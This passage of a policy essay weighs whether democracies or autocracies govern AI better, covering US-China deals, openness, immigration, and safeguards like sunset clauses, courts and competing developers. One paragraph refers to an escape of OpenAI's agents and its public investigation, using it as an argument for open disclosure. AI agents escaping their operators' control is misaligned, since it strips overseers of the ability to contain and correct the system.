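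Terms would be hard to agree on. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports a more basic worry. When its author mentioned American and Soviet nuclear coordination in Beijing, his counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Amodei wants democracies strong enough to contain autocracies, which is hard to reconcile with terms an autocracy would accept.

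So far the agreements have been modest. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) starts from the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The think tank IFP recommends using the two countries' AI talks to prepare ways to verify a larger agreement, which seems worth doing even if no treaty follows soon. An entrenched autocracy could be a credible partner where inspectors have something to count, but there is little reason to trust it otherwise.

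### Is openness a disadvantage?

Gardels argues that open societies are at a disadvantage in governing AI. In the United States, scientists warn about the dangers, politicians disagree, and people suspect companies that ask for regulation of trying to keep out competitors. No institution can take control and impose its decisions as the Chinese Communist Party can.

This is a fair description of how slowly Congress acts, but a government that can impose a policy quickly won't necessarily choose a good one. The Party defines safe AI as AI that agrees with the Party, and anyone who thinks that is a mistake has trouble objecting. The American government can also act fast, but its June order against Anthropic's models, which locked out some of the company's own employees, does little to show that speed is an advantage.

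The response to the escape of OpenAI's agents is the strongest recent case for open criticism. By late July, OpenAI had admitted the incident and Hugging Face was publicly explaining how it had investigated. METR, an outside evaluator, published an investigation in August, and by September the head of a competing company was citing the case as a reason to change how the industry works. In a secret national programme, the people responsible might have hidden the failure from everyone who could learn from it.

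Immigration may matter even more. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022, about 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States had earned their first degrees in China, and slightly fewer had earned theirs in the United States. In 2017, eight Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading language models. Six of them were born outside the United States. Strict clearance rules would therefore put much of the American lead at risk.

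Open publication is a less clear advantage for democracies. Google published the transformer, so Chinese companies could use it as easily as American ones. Free countries also don't always publish more. Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models, and the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* mentions that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what OpenAI's agents had done.

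Anthropic also credits democracies' lead in AI to their innovative companies, but it considers computing power the most important ingredient, and export controls help preserve their advantage in it. The lead is therefore only partial evidence that openness helps a country compete. Criticism and immigration probably help a free country more than they harm it, but publishing the weights of its most capable models may not. A country can keep those weights secret and still disclose its safety failures and the rules for how officials may use AI.

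### Safeguards that have been tried

Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider emergency powers, which helps most when the public has learned something new. Congress set most of the new surveillance powers in the USA Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of these 16 powers permanent, when the public still didn't know that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the collection in 2013. Two years later, with one of the remaining powers about to expire, Congress ended it.

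An expiry date limits a power much less if the official who uses the power can also renew it. US national emergencies lapse unless the president renews them each year, and presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) recommends that AI laws include both expiry dates and a requirement to gather evidence on how well they work. Frazier is mainly worried about burdensome regulation, but the same combination would suit laws that authorize AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, as long as the legislature had to vote on renewal and could see the evidence.

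Independent courts can stop a president even when he says security is at stake. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Chicago while a legal challenge continued. But courts are often slow. Prisoners began arriving at Guantánamo Bay in January 2002, and the Court did not rule until June 2008 that they had a constitutional right to challenge their detention.

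Secrecy is a bigger problem for courts than delay. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government was intercepting their messages. A law could partly fix this by requiring the government to notify people after an investigation ends, or by letting an independent advocate bring cases for people who can't know they are affected.

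Having several competing developers is the least reliable of these safeguards. Competition did not lead any of the three telegraph companies in SHAMROCK to expose the operation. After the 2001 attacks, the phone company Qwest reportedly refused to hand over its customers' calling records, but larger companies cooperated and the programme went ahead. Competition still gives employees who object somewhere else to work, and prevents one project from controlling all the best AI. It would restrain a government more if the law protected companies from retaliation for refusing and evaluators inside each company could report abuses to legislators as well as executives.
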